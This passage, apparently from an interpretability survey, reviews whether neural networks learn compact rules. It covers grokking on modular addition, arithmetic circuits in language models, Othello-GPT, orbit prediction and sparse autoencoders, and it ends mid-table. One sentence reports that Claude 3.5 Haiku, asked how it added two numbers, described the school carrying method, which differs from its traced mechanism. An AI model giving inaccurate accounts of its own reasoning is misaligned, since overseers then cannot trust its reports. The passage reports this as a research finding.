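The table gives all frequencies the same weight, while the real network weights them somewhat unequally. With equal weights, 33 and 1 tie for the second-highest total, after 17. The candidate 18 is only one away from the right answer but gets a negative total.

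Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the network. Of the 512 hidden units in the MLP block, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing their activations with the formulas' values left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss by only 3%. Keeping only the five frequencies in the output lowered the loss by 70%.

The cosines and sines of the five sums correspond to ten directions in the MLP activations. In the reverse test, removing these directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the ln 113 ≈ 4.73 that a network would get by giving every answer the same probability. Four more networks, trained from different starting weights, used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each.

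The network has about 226,000 weights, but this explanation needs only a few formulas and five frequencies. The explanation accounts for about 95% of the variation in the output scores, and the ablations show that the network depends on the steps it describes. The no-rules premise is therefore false for this network.

### Why the rule displaces memorized answers

Nanda and colleagues also used the explanation to follow the circuit during training. In the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized the training data without using the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000, most of the circuit formed gradually, while the test loss hardly changed. Then the network lost its memorized answers, and test accuracy jumped.

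A lack of capacity does not explain the change. Each answer modulo 113 contains about 6.8 bits, so storing the answers for the whole training set takes roughly 26,000 bits, or about 0.12 bits per weight. The lowest estimate of a transformer's capacity in the previous section was several times higher.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the change to weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The total loss is

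L = average of −ln p(correct answer) + (α/2)‖θ‖²,

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. Once every training answer is right, the network can still lower the first term by becoming more confident, but that takes larger weights. A circuit is more efficient if it reaches the same confidence with smaller ones. If the efficient circuit is also slower to learn, the network memorizes first, then gradually shifts its weight to the rule.

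A network needs a larger sum of squared weights to memorize more examples, while the sum it needs for the rule stays the same. Suppose the rule needs a sum of 100 and memorizing needs 0.05 per example. Memorizing 1,000 examples then takes 50, which is less than the rule needs, and memorizing 3,000 takes 150, which is more. The two are equal at 2,000 examples, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size.

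They used the theory to predict that a network that groks and then continues training on a sufficiently small part of the table should go back to memorizing. Nobody had reported this before. In their experiments, test accuracy did fall from 100% to nearly zero, and the dataset size at which this happened did not depend on the strength of weight decay, as the theory implies. Of 200 networks they trained near that size, at least six settled on a mixture of memorizing and generalizing, with test accuracy that improved late but stayed well short of perfect.

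These results fit poorly with the direct-fit view that dense data makes rules unnecessary. Here, denser data made the rule the more efficient solution, and removing data made the network stop using it.

The theory has gaps. Grokking can happen without weight decay, although more slowly, and Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar bias. They do not know why networks learn the generalizing circuit more slowly than the memorizing one. They also assume that no solutions lie between pure memorization and the full rule, but they do not expect this to hold for a task like predicting text.

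### Are the missing sums inside the interpolation zone?

The test questions are a random sample from the same table as the training questions, so answering them is in-distribution prediction. If the pairs are plotted on a 113-by-113 grid, nearly all the unseen ones also lie inside the convex hull of the training pairs. Each number appears about 34 times in each position in the training set, far denser coverage than any collection of photographs could offer. A supporter of direct fit would count every test question as interpolation.

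However, the network receives the two numbers as symbols, not as positions on a grid. Its input amounts to a list of 226 entries, with a 1 for the first number, a 1 for the second and zeros elsewhere. The entries for 50 in the first position and 80 in the second add up to 2 for the pair (50, 80) and to at most 1 for any other pair. The same reasoning applies to every unseen pair, so all of them are outside the hull by the test given earlier.

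Local interpolation among these raw inputs, in which the most similar training examples vote on the answer, would always fail. The examples most similar to (50, 80) share one of its numbers, and none of them has the answer 17, because changing only one of the numbers always changes the answer.

Blending known answers would work better if the network knew the order of the numbers. It could then average the answers for (49, 80) and (51, 80), which are 16 and 18, to get 17 for (50, 80), and this method would go wrong only where the sums wrap around. But the network would first have to learn to arrange the numbers on circles, which is already a large part of learning the rule.

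The direct-fit view predicts that a network will succeed inside its zone, fail outside it and use no rule in either place. This network succeeds inside its zone, but it can't take a question about 200 because it has no symbol for that number. If every equation containing 80 were missing from the training data, nothing in training would determine where 80 belongs on the network's circles. So the first two predictions hold. But the network's accuracy collapses when ablations remove the rule, which contradicts the third prediction and also rules out the reply that the rule is only a by-product of the data.

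### Kernel machines that grok

By Domingos's theorem, a trained network can be written as an approximate kernel machine. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) asked whether an actual kernel machine could grok modular arithmetic without a neural network or gradient descent. Their method repeats two steps.

1. Fit every training example exactly, using a similarity function such as K(x, x′) = (xᵀMx′)². The matrix M determines how much each combination of input entries counts.
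2. Measure which directions in the input most affect the fitted function, on average over the training examples, and update M to emphasize them.

M starts out treating all symbols as unrelated. On arithmetic modulo 61, the machine had zero training error from the first round but at first got almost none of the unseen questions right. The test loss stayed roughly constant for about eight rounds, and then accuracy on the unseen questions rose sharply to 100%. Since the machine fitted the training data perfectly throughout, the improvement came entirely from the change in M.

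For addition, the part of M that connects the first number with the second had developed stripes. It was close to what mathematicians call a circulant matrix, with entries that depended only on the two numbers' relative positions on the dial. Multiplying a sine wave by a circulant matrix changes its height and shifts it but leaves its frequency the same, so the matrix acts on each frequency separately, as the transformer's circles do. Mallinar and colleagues found the same stripes in small neural networks. When they transformed the inputs with a *random* circulant matrix, an ordinary kernel machine generalized without learning any features.

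They also proved that kernel machines with suitable circulant matrices carry out exactly the Fourier algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found. The proof covers machines trained on the complete table, with a separate matrix for each possible answer, so it links the stripes to the algorithm but doesn't explain why the machines answer unseen questions correctly.

This machine is an interpolator by construction, but after enough rounds it also has the structure of a trigonometric algorithm, so interpolation and algorithms are compatible. It interpolates just as much in the first round, when it fails, as in the last, when it succeeds. The difference is that by the last round it has acquired a similarity measure that a person can describe in a sentence.

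The result also limits the circuit-efficiency theory. Mallinar and colleagues point out that no explanation based on the size of a network's weights can apply to a kernel machine. Miller, O'Neill and Bui found grokking even in linear regression (*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, 2023). Efficiency therefore can't be the general cause of grokking, though it may still explain grokking in transformers with weight decay, where the theory predicted new behavior.

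### Clocks, pizzas and cosets

Networks that add perfectly can use different algorithms. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the algorithm above the clock, because it adds two angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues found a second algorithm, the pizza, in similar transformers whose attention was held constant. The pizza also places numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint of the two points.

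On a clock face, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both make 8, and the midpoint of each pair lies toward 4 o'clock. The sum 9 + 11 also makes 8 after wrapping around, and its midpoint lies toward 10 o'clock, on the opposite half of the same line through the center. Each answer has its own line, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on. This requires absolute values, which ReLU units compute easily, while the clock algorithm requires multiplication.

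The pizza's weakness is numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoints for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are both at the center, although the answers differ. With an odd modulus no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close, and the score shrinks accordingly:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The clock formula lacks the pizza formula's first factor. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. A single circle gave only 33% accuracy, so the network needs several to compensate for one another's weak spots.

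Both algorithms give the right answer every time, so test scores don't show which one a network uses. Which one it learns depends on details such as its width and how much it can use attention, and some networks may mix the two. A correct explanation of one network could therefore easily be wrong for another.

Many networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task had circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Their threshold for counting an arrangement as circular was strict, so some of these networks may have narrowly missed it. Even so, *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) seems to overstate the evidence when it calls circular structure a robust regularity and cites Zhong and colleagues'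 paper among its seven examples.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm. The argument starts from the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number below 91 belongs to both sets.

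This can't work exactly for 113, which is prime, but each frequency does something similar. At frequency 14, the candidates 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33 all score above 0.99 because they are eight apart. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. The other frequencies give high scores to different sets, and 17 is the only candidate that scores highly at every frequency. The researchers prove that the number of frequencies needed for one candidate to score clearly above the rest grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed that pattern. In networks with up to four layers, they could replace the units' activity with combinations of simple waves without losing accuracy.

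The coset account covers both the clock and pizza algorithms by leaving out how they differ. For example, it omits that a pizza network's output is least confident when the two numbers are nearly opposite. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) describes the general difficulty that one algorithm can match many circuits and one circuit can match many algorithms. There may be no single correct answer to which algorithm a network uses until someone specifies how much detail matters. This complicates the search for faithful explanations, but it gives little support to the premise that networks learn no rules, since the clock, the pizza and the coset account are all compact rules.

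### Multiplication and permutations

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) examined other modular operations and warned that many would be hard to analyze because there is no known algorithm to look for. Multiplication modulo a prime seemed difficult because networks that learned it appeared to use every frequency at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent complexity to the choice of coordinates.

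Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, with 2 = 3², 6 = 3³ and 5 = 3⁵. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their exponents, 2 + 3 = 5, which gives 3⁵, or 5. If a researcher relabels each number by its exponent, multiplication becomes addition, and a few clean frequencies reappear in the network. Mallinar and colleagues had to reorder the numbers in the same way before they could see stripes in their matrices for multiplication. They warn that similar structure may go unnoticed in other tasks because nobody has the right mathematical insight. Failing to see a rule in a network is therefore weak evidence that the network has none.

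Addition modulo 113 is a group operation, and so is applying one permutation, or reordering, of a set of objects after another. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended the analysis of modular addition to groups more generally. It proposed an algorithm that represents each element as a matrix and combines elements by multiplying the matrices, much as the clock algorithm combines rotations. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead.

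McCracken and colleagues have a stake in this dispute because their own theory predicts cosets. They conjecture that networks learn exact or approximate cosets for every group, but their experiments covered only modular addition. Earlier work by Power and colleagues offers some support. Their picture of a network trained on permutations of five objects shows clusters that are cosets, but it doesn't show how the network computes with them.

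### How far these results generalize

A single clear counterexample refutes the claim that no interpolating network contains a compact rule. But the argument that interpretability has a limit requires only the weaker claim that *most* of what a large model does involves no such rule, and the modular addition results are little evidence either way.

Modular addition is unusually well suited to learning a rule. A short formula determines every answer without noise, and the training set contains 30% of all possible questions. The network went through that set thousands of times under strong weight decay. A language model trains on a tiny fraction of possible texts, usually once each, and no short formula determines the next word. The same kind of solution does appear in some other architectures. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026)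 found periodic features and trigonometric identities in an image generator that adds numbers shown as pictures, though the underlying task was still modular addition.

The task is also favorable to researchers because mathematicians have understood it for centuries, but Nanda and colleagues still needed a great deal of manual work to explain one circuit in one small network. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that knowing a network can add with waves does not explain why training finds that solution. Some small networks have not been explained yet, including many without circular embeddings.

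Simon and colleagues expect a theory of realistic deep learning to break down in many small, handcrafted cases. If they are right, conclusions from such cases may not carry over to realistic models. Language models also learn to add, but sums are a tiny part of the text they learn to predict, so researchers have to look inside them to find out whether they use anything like a clock algorithm.

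## Rules and heuristics in language models

Three studies have examined how language models add internally. One found a large collection of narrow rules. Another found a trigonometric method much like the clock algorithm, and the third found separate paths for computing the rough size of the answer and its last digit. In each case the model gives its answer without writing out any steps.

### Three accounts of addition

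In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, models with 6 to 70 billion parameters. They patched activations between prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and "21 + 17 =" and found a circuit of a few attention heads and most of the MLP blocks. The heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position, where the later MLP blocks produce the answer. On prompts the smaller Llama gets right, the circuit alone kept 96% of the full model's score for the correct answer.

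About 200 neurons (hidden units) per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for these later blocks to work. Many of them respond to a simple pattern and raise the scores of matching answers. For example, one fires for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to such patterns.

A few heuristics together can give an answer that none of them gives alone. If one neuron promotes results from 150 to 180, another promotes results ending in 8, and a third promotes results from 140 to 165, then 158 is the only result that all three promote.

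When Nikankin and colleagues removed every neuron of one heuristic type, accuracy on the prompts it applies to fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%. Accuracy on other prompts generally fell less. Removing neurons from all the heuristics that apply to a prompt lowered accuracy much more, and in Pythia, removing 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring it close to zero. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm or memorized answers.

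Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, but started with how these models represent numbers. They used all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, of which GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. In each model, the activations for a number lie close to a generalized helix. One coordinate grows steadily with the number, and the others place it on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, for example, 36 and 96 share a position because both end in 6. Adding two numbers then means adding their positions on each circle:

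| Number | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 36 |
| 59 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 59 |
| 95 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 95 |

The circle with period 100 would be enough if the positions were exact, but neighboring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle with period 10 they are 36° apart, which makes the last digit much more reliable.

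Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by replacing GPT-J's activations for a number with the helix's approximation of them, which needs only nine values to describe. At the best layer, this raised the right answer's score 86% as much as patching in the real activations did. A polynomial curve with the same number of terms reached 37%. Removing the helix directions hurt performance about as much as removing the activations entirely.

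In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two numbers to the last position, MLP blocks 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later blocks turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough to answer 80% of the prompts. Replacing these neurons' real inputs with simple wave formulas preserved roughly 75% of the performance. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. They suspect it uses the same trigonometric identities as the modular-addition network.

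*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, computes 36 + 59. The method replaces the model's neurons with more readable features and maps how these features affect one another on a single prompt. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another has a feature for "6 plus 9", which leads to "the sum ends in 5". Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

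Anthropic's researchers also suppressed parts of the last-digit path in the real model. Without the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, and without those for a number ending in 9, it answered 91. The tens digit stayed the same both times. A model that looked up each of the 10,000 sums separately would have no such parts to suppress. Each map covers one prompt and omits part of the computation, so it doesn't measure the share of behavior explained, as the 96% figure does for Llama. When asked how it had found the answer, Haiku described the school method of carrying the 1, which differs from the method in the map.

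### How the accounts fit together

The first two accounts can describe the same neuron. Suppose a neuron computes

cos(2π(s − 5)/10),

where s is the sum, and fires when the result is above 0.9. For s = 95 the cosine is 1, and for 94 or 96 it is 0.81, so the neuron fires only when the sum ends in 5. Nikankin and colleagues could list it as a heuristic for results that end in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark could say that it reads the circle with period 10. Haiku's last-digit path also repeats every ten numbers, while its rough-size path does the work of the slower waves and the steadily growing coordinate.

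A later study, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), found neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that fit both descriptions. To answer questions such as "what month is six months after August?", the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and converts 14 to February in later layers. It also represents the months on a circle of twelve, so it could have found the answer by rotating that circle. A set of 28 neurons in one MLP block, about 0.2% of the block, adds numbers in questions about months, weekdays and hours as well as in ordinary sums. The neurons form groups, and each group computes the sum on a circle with a particular period, such as 2, 5 or 10.

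To check this, Feucht and colleagues copied activity from the question about August into an unrelated addition prompt, and the model answered 14. Across all the month questions, copying activity this way produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time. The model had often computed the right sum even when it named the wrong month, so some of its errors came from converting the sum to a month.

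The accounts still differ on how the model produces the sum. Nikankin and colleagues describe independent heuristics that each support certain answers, while the other two groups find a representation of the sum that later layers read. A limit on what one neuron can do suggests why both could be right. A simple neuron adds a contribution from each of the two numbers and fires if the total is above zero. Write p(a) and q(b) for these contributions. If the neuron fires for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, then

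[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] > 0.

The same four terms can be regrouped as [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)], so the neuron must also fire for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. No neuron of this kind can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in one step. The network needs intermediate neurons for narrower cases, such as Haiku's "6 plus 9", and these look like heuristics when examined individually. Llama's neurons can also multiply two totals, so the limit is less strict for them.

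### What separates a rule from a collection of heuristics

Every calculator adds with logic gates that each handle a few bits, so narrow parts don't show that a system lacks an algorithm. *Mathematical Informatics* (2026) argues that an algorithm should be a succinct and intelligible description of the programs that implement it. This makes being an algorithm a property of how the parts fit together. Three kinds of evidence help to decide whether a network's parts amount to a rule:

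- **Range of inputs.** A rule applies the same steps to every input of a certain kind. A heuristic covers only some of them, such as subtractions with results from 150 to 180.
- **Shared intermediate values.** A rule computes quantities that later steps can use for different purposes. Independent heuristics go directly from features of the input to scores for answers.
- **Behavior on rare inputs.** A rule should work about as well on rare inputs as on common ones. Heuristics become unreliable where the training data offered few examples.

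All three are matters of degree, and addition does well on the first two. Haiku's "6 plus 9" feature is active far beyond arithmetic prompts. It fires in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation starts at minute 6 and should last about 39 minutes. It also fires in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose publication year, 1995, is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

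Haiku and Llama each also share intermediate values between computations. Haiku computes 9 on the way to completing "(4 + 5) * 3" with 27, and the features that would normally make it output 9 feed the multiplication instead. In Llama, the 14 computed for a question about months works as a number when patched into an ordinary sum.

The evidence on rare inputs is less clear. All three of Kantamneni and Tegmark's models did worse on larger numbers, and two of them got about a fifth of two-digit sums wrong. A correct algorithm could make such errors only if it were carried out with noisy values, and the errors should then mostly be near misses. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a model by Wen and colleagues in which errors in ten-digit sums tend to be off by one, because noise pushes an internal carry signal over the boundary between two digits.

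Nikankin and colleagues tested whether wrong answers came from missing heuristics and found that they did not. Prompts the models answered wrongly had more applicable heuristics on average than prompts they answered correctly, but the heuristics gave the right answer slightly less total support. This fits noise better than missing rules. On balance, these models seem to add by a general but imprecise procedure built from narrow heuristics.

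That conclusion may not carry over to other abilities, or even to other models. Llama treats a number such as 226 as a single token, while Gemma-2-9B splits numbers into digits and so needs extra steps to combine them. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) favors heuristics as an explanation of how models compare quantities, but notes that the same model may also use exact computation.

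### The Othello model

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A legal move traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change color. Anyone who sees only the list of moves has to track these changes to know which moves are legal next.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, now called Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello games, without showing it a board or the rules. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later tested the model and found that its top prediction was a legal move in 99.94% of positions.

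Li and colleagues tested whether the model tracks the board by training probes, small models that predict the state of each square from the activations. Nonlinear probes were right up to 98% of the time, but linear ones, which only take weighted sums, stayed below 80%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a nonlinear probe might be computing the board state itself instead of reading it from the model.

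Follow-up work led by Neel Nanda in 2023 largely removed this doubt. Othello-GPT records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) reports that linear probes with these labels were right more than 99% of the time from the end of the fourth layer onward. Probes might still succeed by using only who played on each square, without tracking any changes of color. *How High Is 0.6?* compared the probes with summaries of who played where and found that the evidence for an internal board is strongest with the player-or-opponent labels.

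The internal board also affects the model's output. When researchers changed one disc in the activations, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one.

These experiments show that the model computes a board, but not how it does so. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin et al., 2024) found many local rules. One of them is roughly "if A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". This rule sometimes fires when it shouldn't, and later layers then correct the board. Some neurons detect arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. There are 1,036 such arrangements, and Lin and colleagues found neurons that identify about 90% of them well.

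Removing these neurons from the middle layers lowered the probability of the move they support by only 1.5% on average, though the probabilities of other moves hardly changed. Lin and colleagues' best guess is that the model is just a collection of independent heuristics, but they can't rule out that it also contains a short algorithm.

Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. They described each neuron with a decision tree, a series of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, and the trees accurately predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer. The model still predicted legal moves well when the trees' outputs replaced these neurons and similar ones in other layers, but it did much worse when the researchers removed the neurons instead.

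Singh and colleagues also removed the neurons that detect one specific arrangement. For squares away from the center, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases, compared with 8% when a different arrangement made the move legal. The neurons evidently behave as the trees describe, but in most cases something else in the network also supports the move.

Whether this counts as a rule depends partly on how one describes it. A single description generates all 1,036 arrangements, namely a line of one or more opposing discs with an empty square at one end and one's own disc at the other. Counting every square, direction and length gives 672 arrangements along rows and columns and 364 along diagonals, for a total of exactly 1,036. A commenter on the 2024 post compares this with a program for checking legal moves. Its source code may be a few short loops,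 but the processor carries out a long series of local checks, which could look like unrelated heuristics if they all ran at once.

Othello-GPT's architecture also rules out the most obvious algorithm, replaying the game move by move, because that takes up to 60 sequential steps and the model has only eight layers. It therefore needs a parallel method, and local rules that correct one another may be close to the best one available.

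The three kinds of evidence are mixed for Othello-GPT. Its parts are narrow, although together they cover nearly every way a move can be legal. Its representation of the board is clearly a shared intermediate value, since many different neurons use it.

Positions after a pass, when a player with no legal move has had to skip a turn, are a rare but useful case. The list of moves doesn't mark passes, so the model has to infer whose turn it is. Its top prediction was still legal 98.67% of the time in these positions, but the error rate was more than 20 times the overall rate. This looks more like a collection of heuristics than a rule, though the missing information also makes the task harder.

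Other networks trained on board games may do more than match patterns. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the chess engine Leela represents the best future moves, and that its choice of move depends on these representations in certain positions.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect. They then tested whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between a planet and its sun is

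F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

A model that already used Newton's law of gravitation should easily learn to predict the force. Vafa and colleagues trained the transformer further on examples of forces, then used a program to find the formula that best fit its predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

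Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer has learned piecemeal heuristics. The result is good evidence that the transformer did not learn Newton's law, but weaker evidence that it learned no general rule at all. Johannes Kepler described each planet's orbit as an ellipse without any concept of gravitational force. A network that fitted an ellipse to a planet's past positions and continued along it would be using a compact rule, but could still fail this test.

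Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found in *From Kepler to Newton* that small changes in training can produce either rule. The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 arbitrary symbols, so it had to learn from the data which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly, so it could hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

When Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs, transformers learned to fit ellipses. When the researchers also limited the input to the most recent positions, the transformers developed representations of Newtonian force. This makes sense because, over short intervals, Newton's laws determine the next position from the last two. The experiments used simplified orbits around a fixed sun, and the researchers knew which laws to look for, so the results show that transformers can learn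 such laws but not that they usually will.

Vafa and colleagues also tested models trained on Othello, and the results seem to contradict the work on probes. After training on new tasks that depended only on the board, the models often gave different answers for move lists that led to the same board. On this measure, a transformer already trained on Othello did no better than an untrained one (0.703 and 0.708, where 1 is perfect). When a model had to output the board itself, it often got some discs wrong without changing which moves were legal, so it had recovered "enough of" the board for its original task.

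Probes and edits show what a network uses to predict moves, while Vafa and colleagues' test shows what it builds on when it learns something new. A network could rely on its internal board to predict moves but not to learn a new task. Researchers who find a rule in a network therefore can't assume that the network will apply it to other tasks.

### Heuristics and the direct-fit view

Hasson and colleagues would expect many local fits that work within the range of the training data and no general law behind them. The orbit model matches this best, since it behaved as if it had a different law for each sample. The narrow neurons in the other models partly match it, because training produces them gradually and each covers only a fraction of the inputs.

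But these neurons do more than blend the answers to similar examples. Haiku's "6 plus 9" feature responds to both an addition prompt and a journal citation, which have almost nothing in common except the relevant digits. The neurons also produce values, such as a sum or a board state, that the network can use elsewhere. This is compatible with the direct-fit view, but averaging or finding the nearest neighbor would not produce it.

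Whether the no-rules premise holds for networks that use heuristics therefore depends on how much of a task a "compact rule" must cover. If a rule can cover a small part of the task, the premise is false for these networks, because they contain hundreds or thousands of such rules. If a rule must cover the whole task, the premise may hold for the orbit model, is doubtful for Othello-GPT and is probably false for addition in Llama. Even where the premise holds, people might learn something from a long list of readable heuristics.

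The list for addition in Llama would have up to 3,200 entries, far fewer than a table of answers, which would need about 500,000 to cover the sums with results up to 1,000. But the list may add little by the measure that Barez and colleagues propose. Someone who assumes that the model adds correctly will predict 98% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to two-digit sums without any explanation. An explanation could improve only on the other 2%, and the slight difference in support between right and wrong answers suggests that the list wouldn't predict these errors well.

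The list is more useful for predicting the effects of changing the network. A reader of Singh and colleagues' decision trees can use a few of the 913 entries to find which neurons detect a given diagonal and predict which move will become less likely without those neurons. People can therefore understand parts of a network without a compact rule for the whole, which counts against a strict version of the brevity premise.

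Proving from such a list of heuristics that the model never makes a certain mistake would be much harder. Heuristics add up and correct one another, so they must also be checked in combination, and 3,200 heuristics form about five million pairs.

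## How much of a large model the known circuits explain

Researchers chose addition and Othello because they are easy to study. Nobody has a comparable account of most of what a large language model does, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure the share that known circuits explain. The percentages they report measure different things, such as how often a substitute model gives the same output.

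### Two early circuits

One of the earliest circuits that researchers described in language models copies from earlier text. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and "Aunt" appears again later, an attention head called an induction head attends to the token that followed the first "Aunt" and raises the probability of "Sally". In 2022, Olsson and colleagues linked induction heads to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

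In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this link by mixing short, repeated sequences of random tokens into the training text of models with up to a billion parameters. The models' induction heads became more active, but in-context learning did not reliably improve. Ablating the most active 2% of induction heads in each layer did more harm than ablating random heads, and the relative loss was largest in models trained on ordinary text alone. Induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but a model whose heads copy more strongly doesn't necessarily depend on them more.

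The second circuit completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that a group of attention heads in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, detects the repeated name and copies the other one. This rule is compact, but other models may not use it. Sun and Toneva cite later studies in which two sizes of GPT-2 shared a circuit for this task, while the Pythia models used a different one. Such sentences are also a tiny part of what GPT-2 can complete.

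### Sparse autoencoders

Both circuits consist of whole attention heads, which can have many unrelated roles in other texts. Single neurons often have several unrelated roles too. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space.

For example, two neurons can represent three concepts with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart. The first neuron responds to all three concepts, so its activation alone is ambiguous. If only the first concept is present, the activations are (1, 0). The dot products of these activations with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero leaves only the first concept. If the first two concepts are both present, each has a dot product of only about 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition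 therefore works best when few concepts are present at once.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It is a separate network that converts a model's activations x into a much longer list of feature values f, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activations:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)  
x̂ = Df.

Training adjusts W, b and D to minimize

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, the second penalizes active features, and λ sets the balance between them. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Researchers usually infer what a feature represents from the texts that activate it most.

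The error, x − x̂, is the part of the activations that no feature explains. A larger autoencoder leaves less error, but its features also tend to be narrower. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a related method to look for a feature that makes Claude 3.5 Haiku say "during". They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with this word, but no feature was active on all twelve. A general feature can also stop covering cases that have their own narrow features, so that it represents something like "U.S. cities except New York and Los Angeles". An explanation in terms of features can therefore become longer as it becomes more accurate.

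### Attribution graphs

An autoencoder finds features but does not show how one leads to another. To trace these links, Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder, which uses sparse features to predict an MLP block's output from its input. In their version, each feature can also contribute to the output of every later MLP block. Substituting these predictions for the MLP blocks' real outputs gives a replacement model.

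The first test of the method used a small model with 18 layers. The largest replacement model had 10 million features, and its top choice for the next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Agreement is probably higher on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens.

To study a single prompt, the researchers add the error back at each layer. They also hold the attention patterns fixed, which determine how much each head reads from each token. The correction guarantees that the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original, so the match is not evidence that the features explain the output.

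In the corrected model, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors. Feature s contributes

A = aₛ · w

to feature t, where aₛ is the activation of s and w is the strength of the connection between them. An attribution graph draws these contributions as arrows. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", paths run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for saying their first letters, and from there to the answer.

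A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the researchers remove the parts with little influence. They score what remains by its completeness, roughly the share of input to the important nodes that comes from features and tokens still in the graph. For one graph of another acronym, they report these scores:

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
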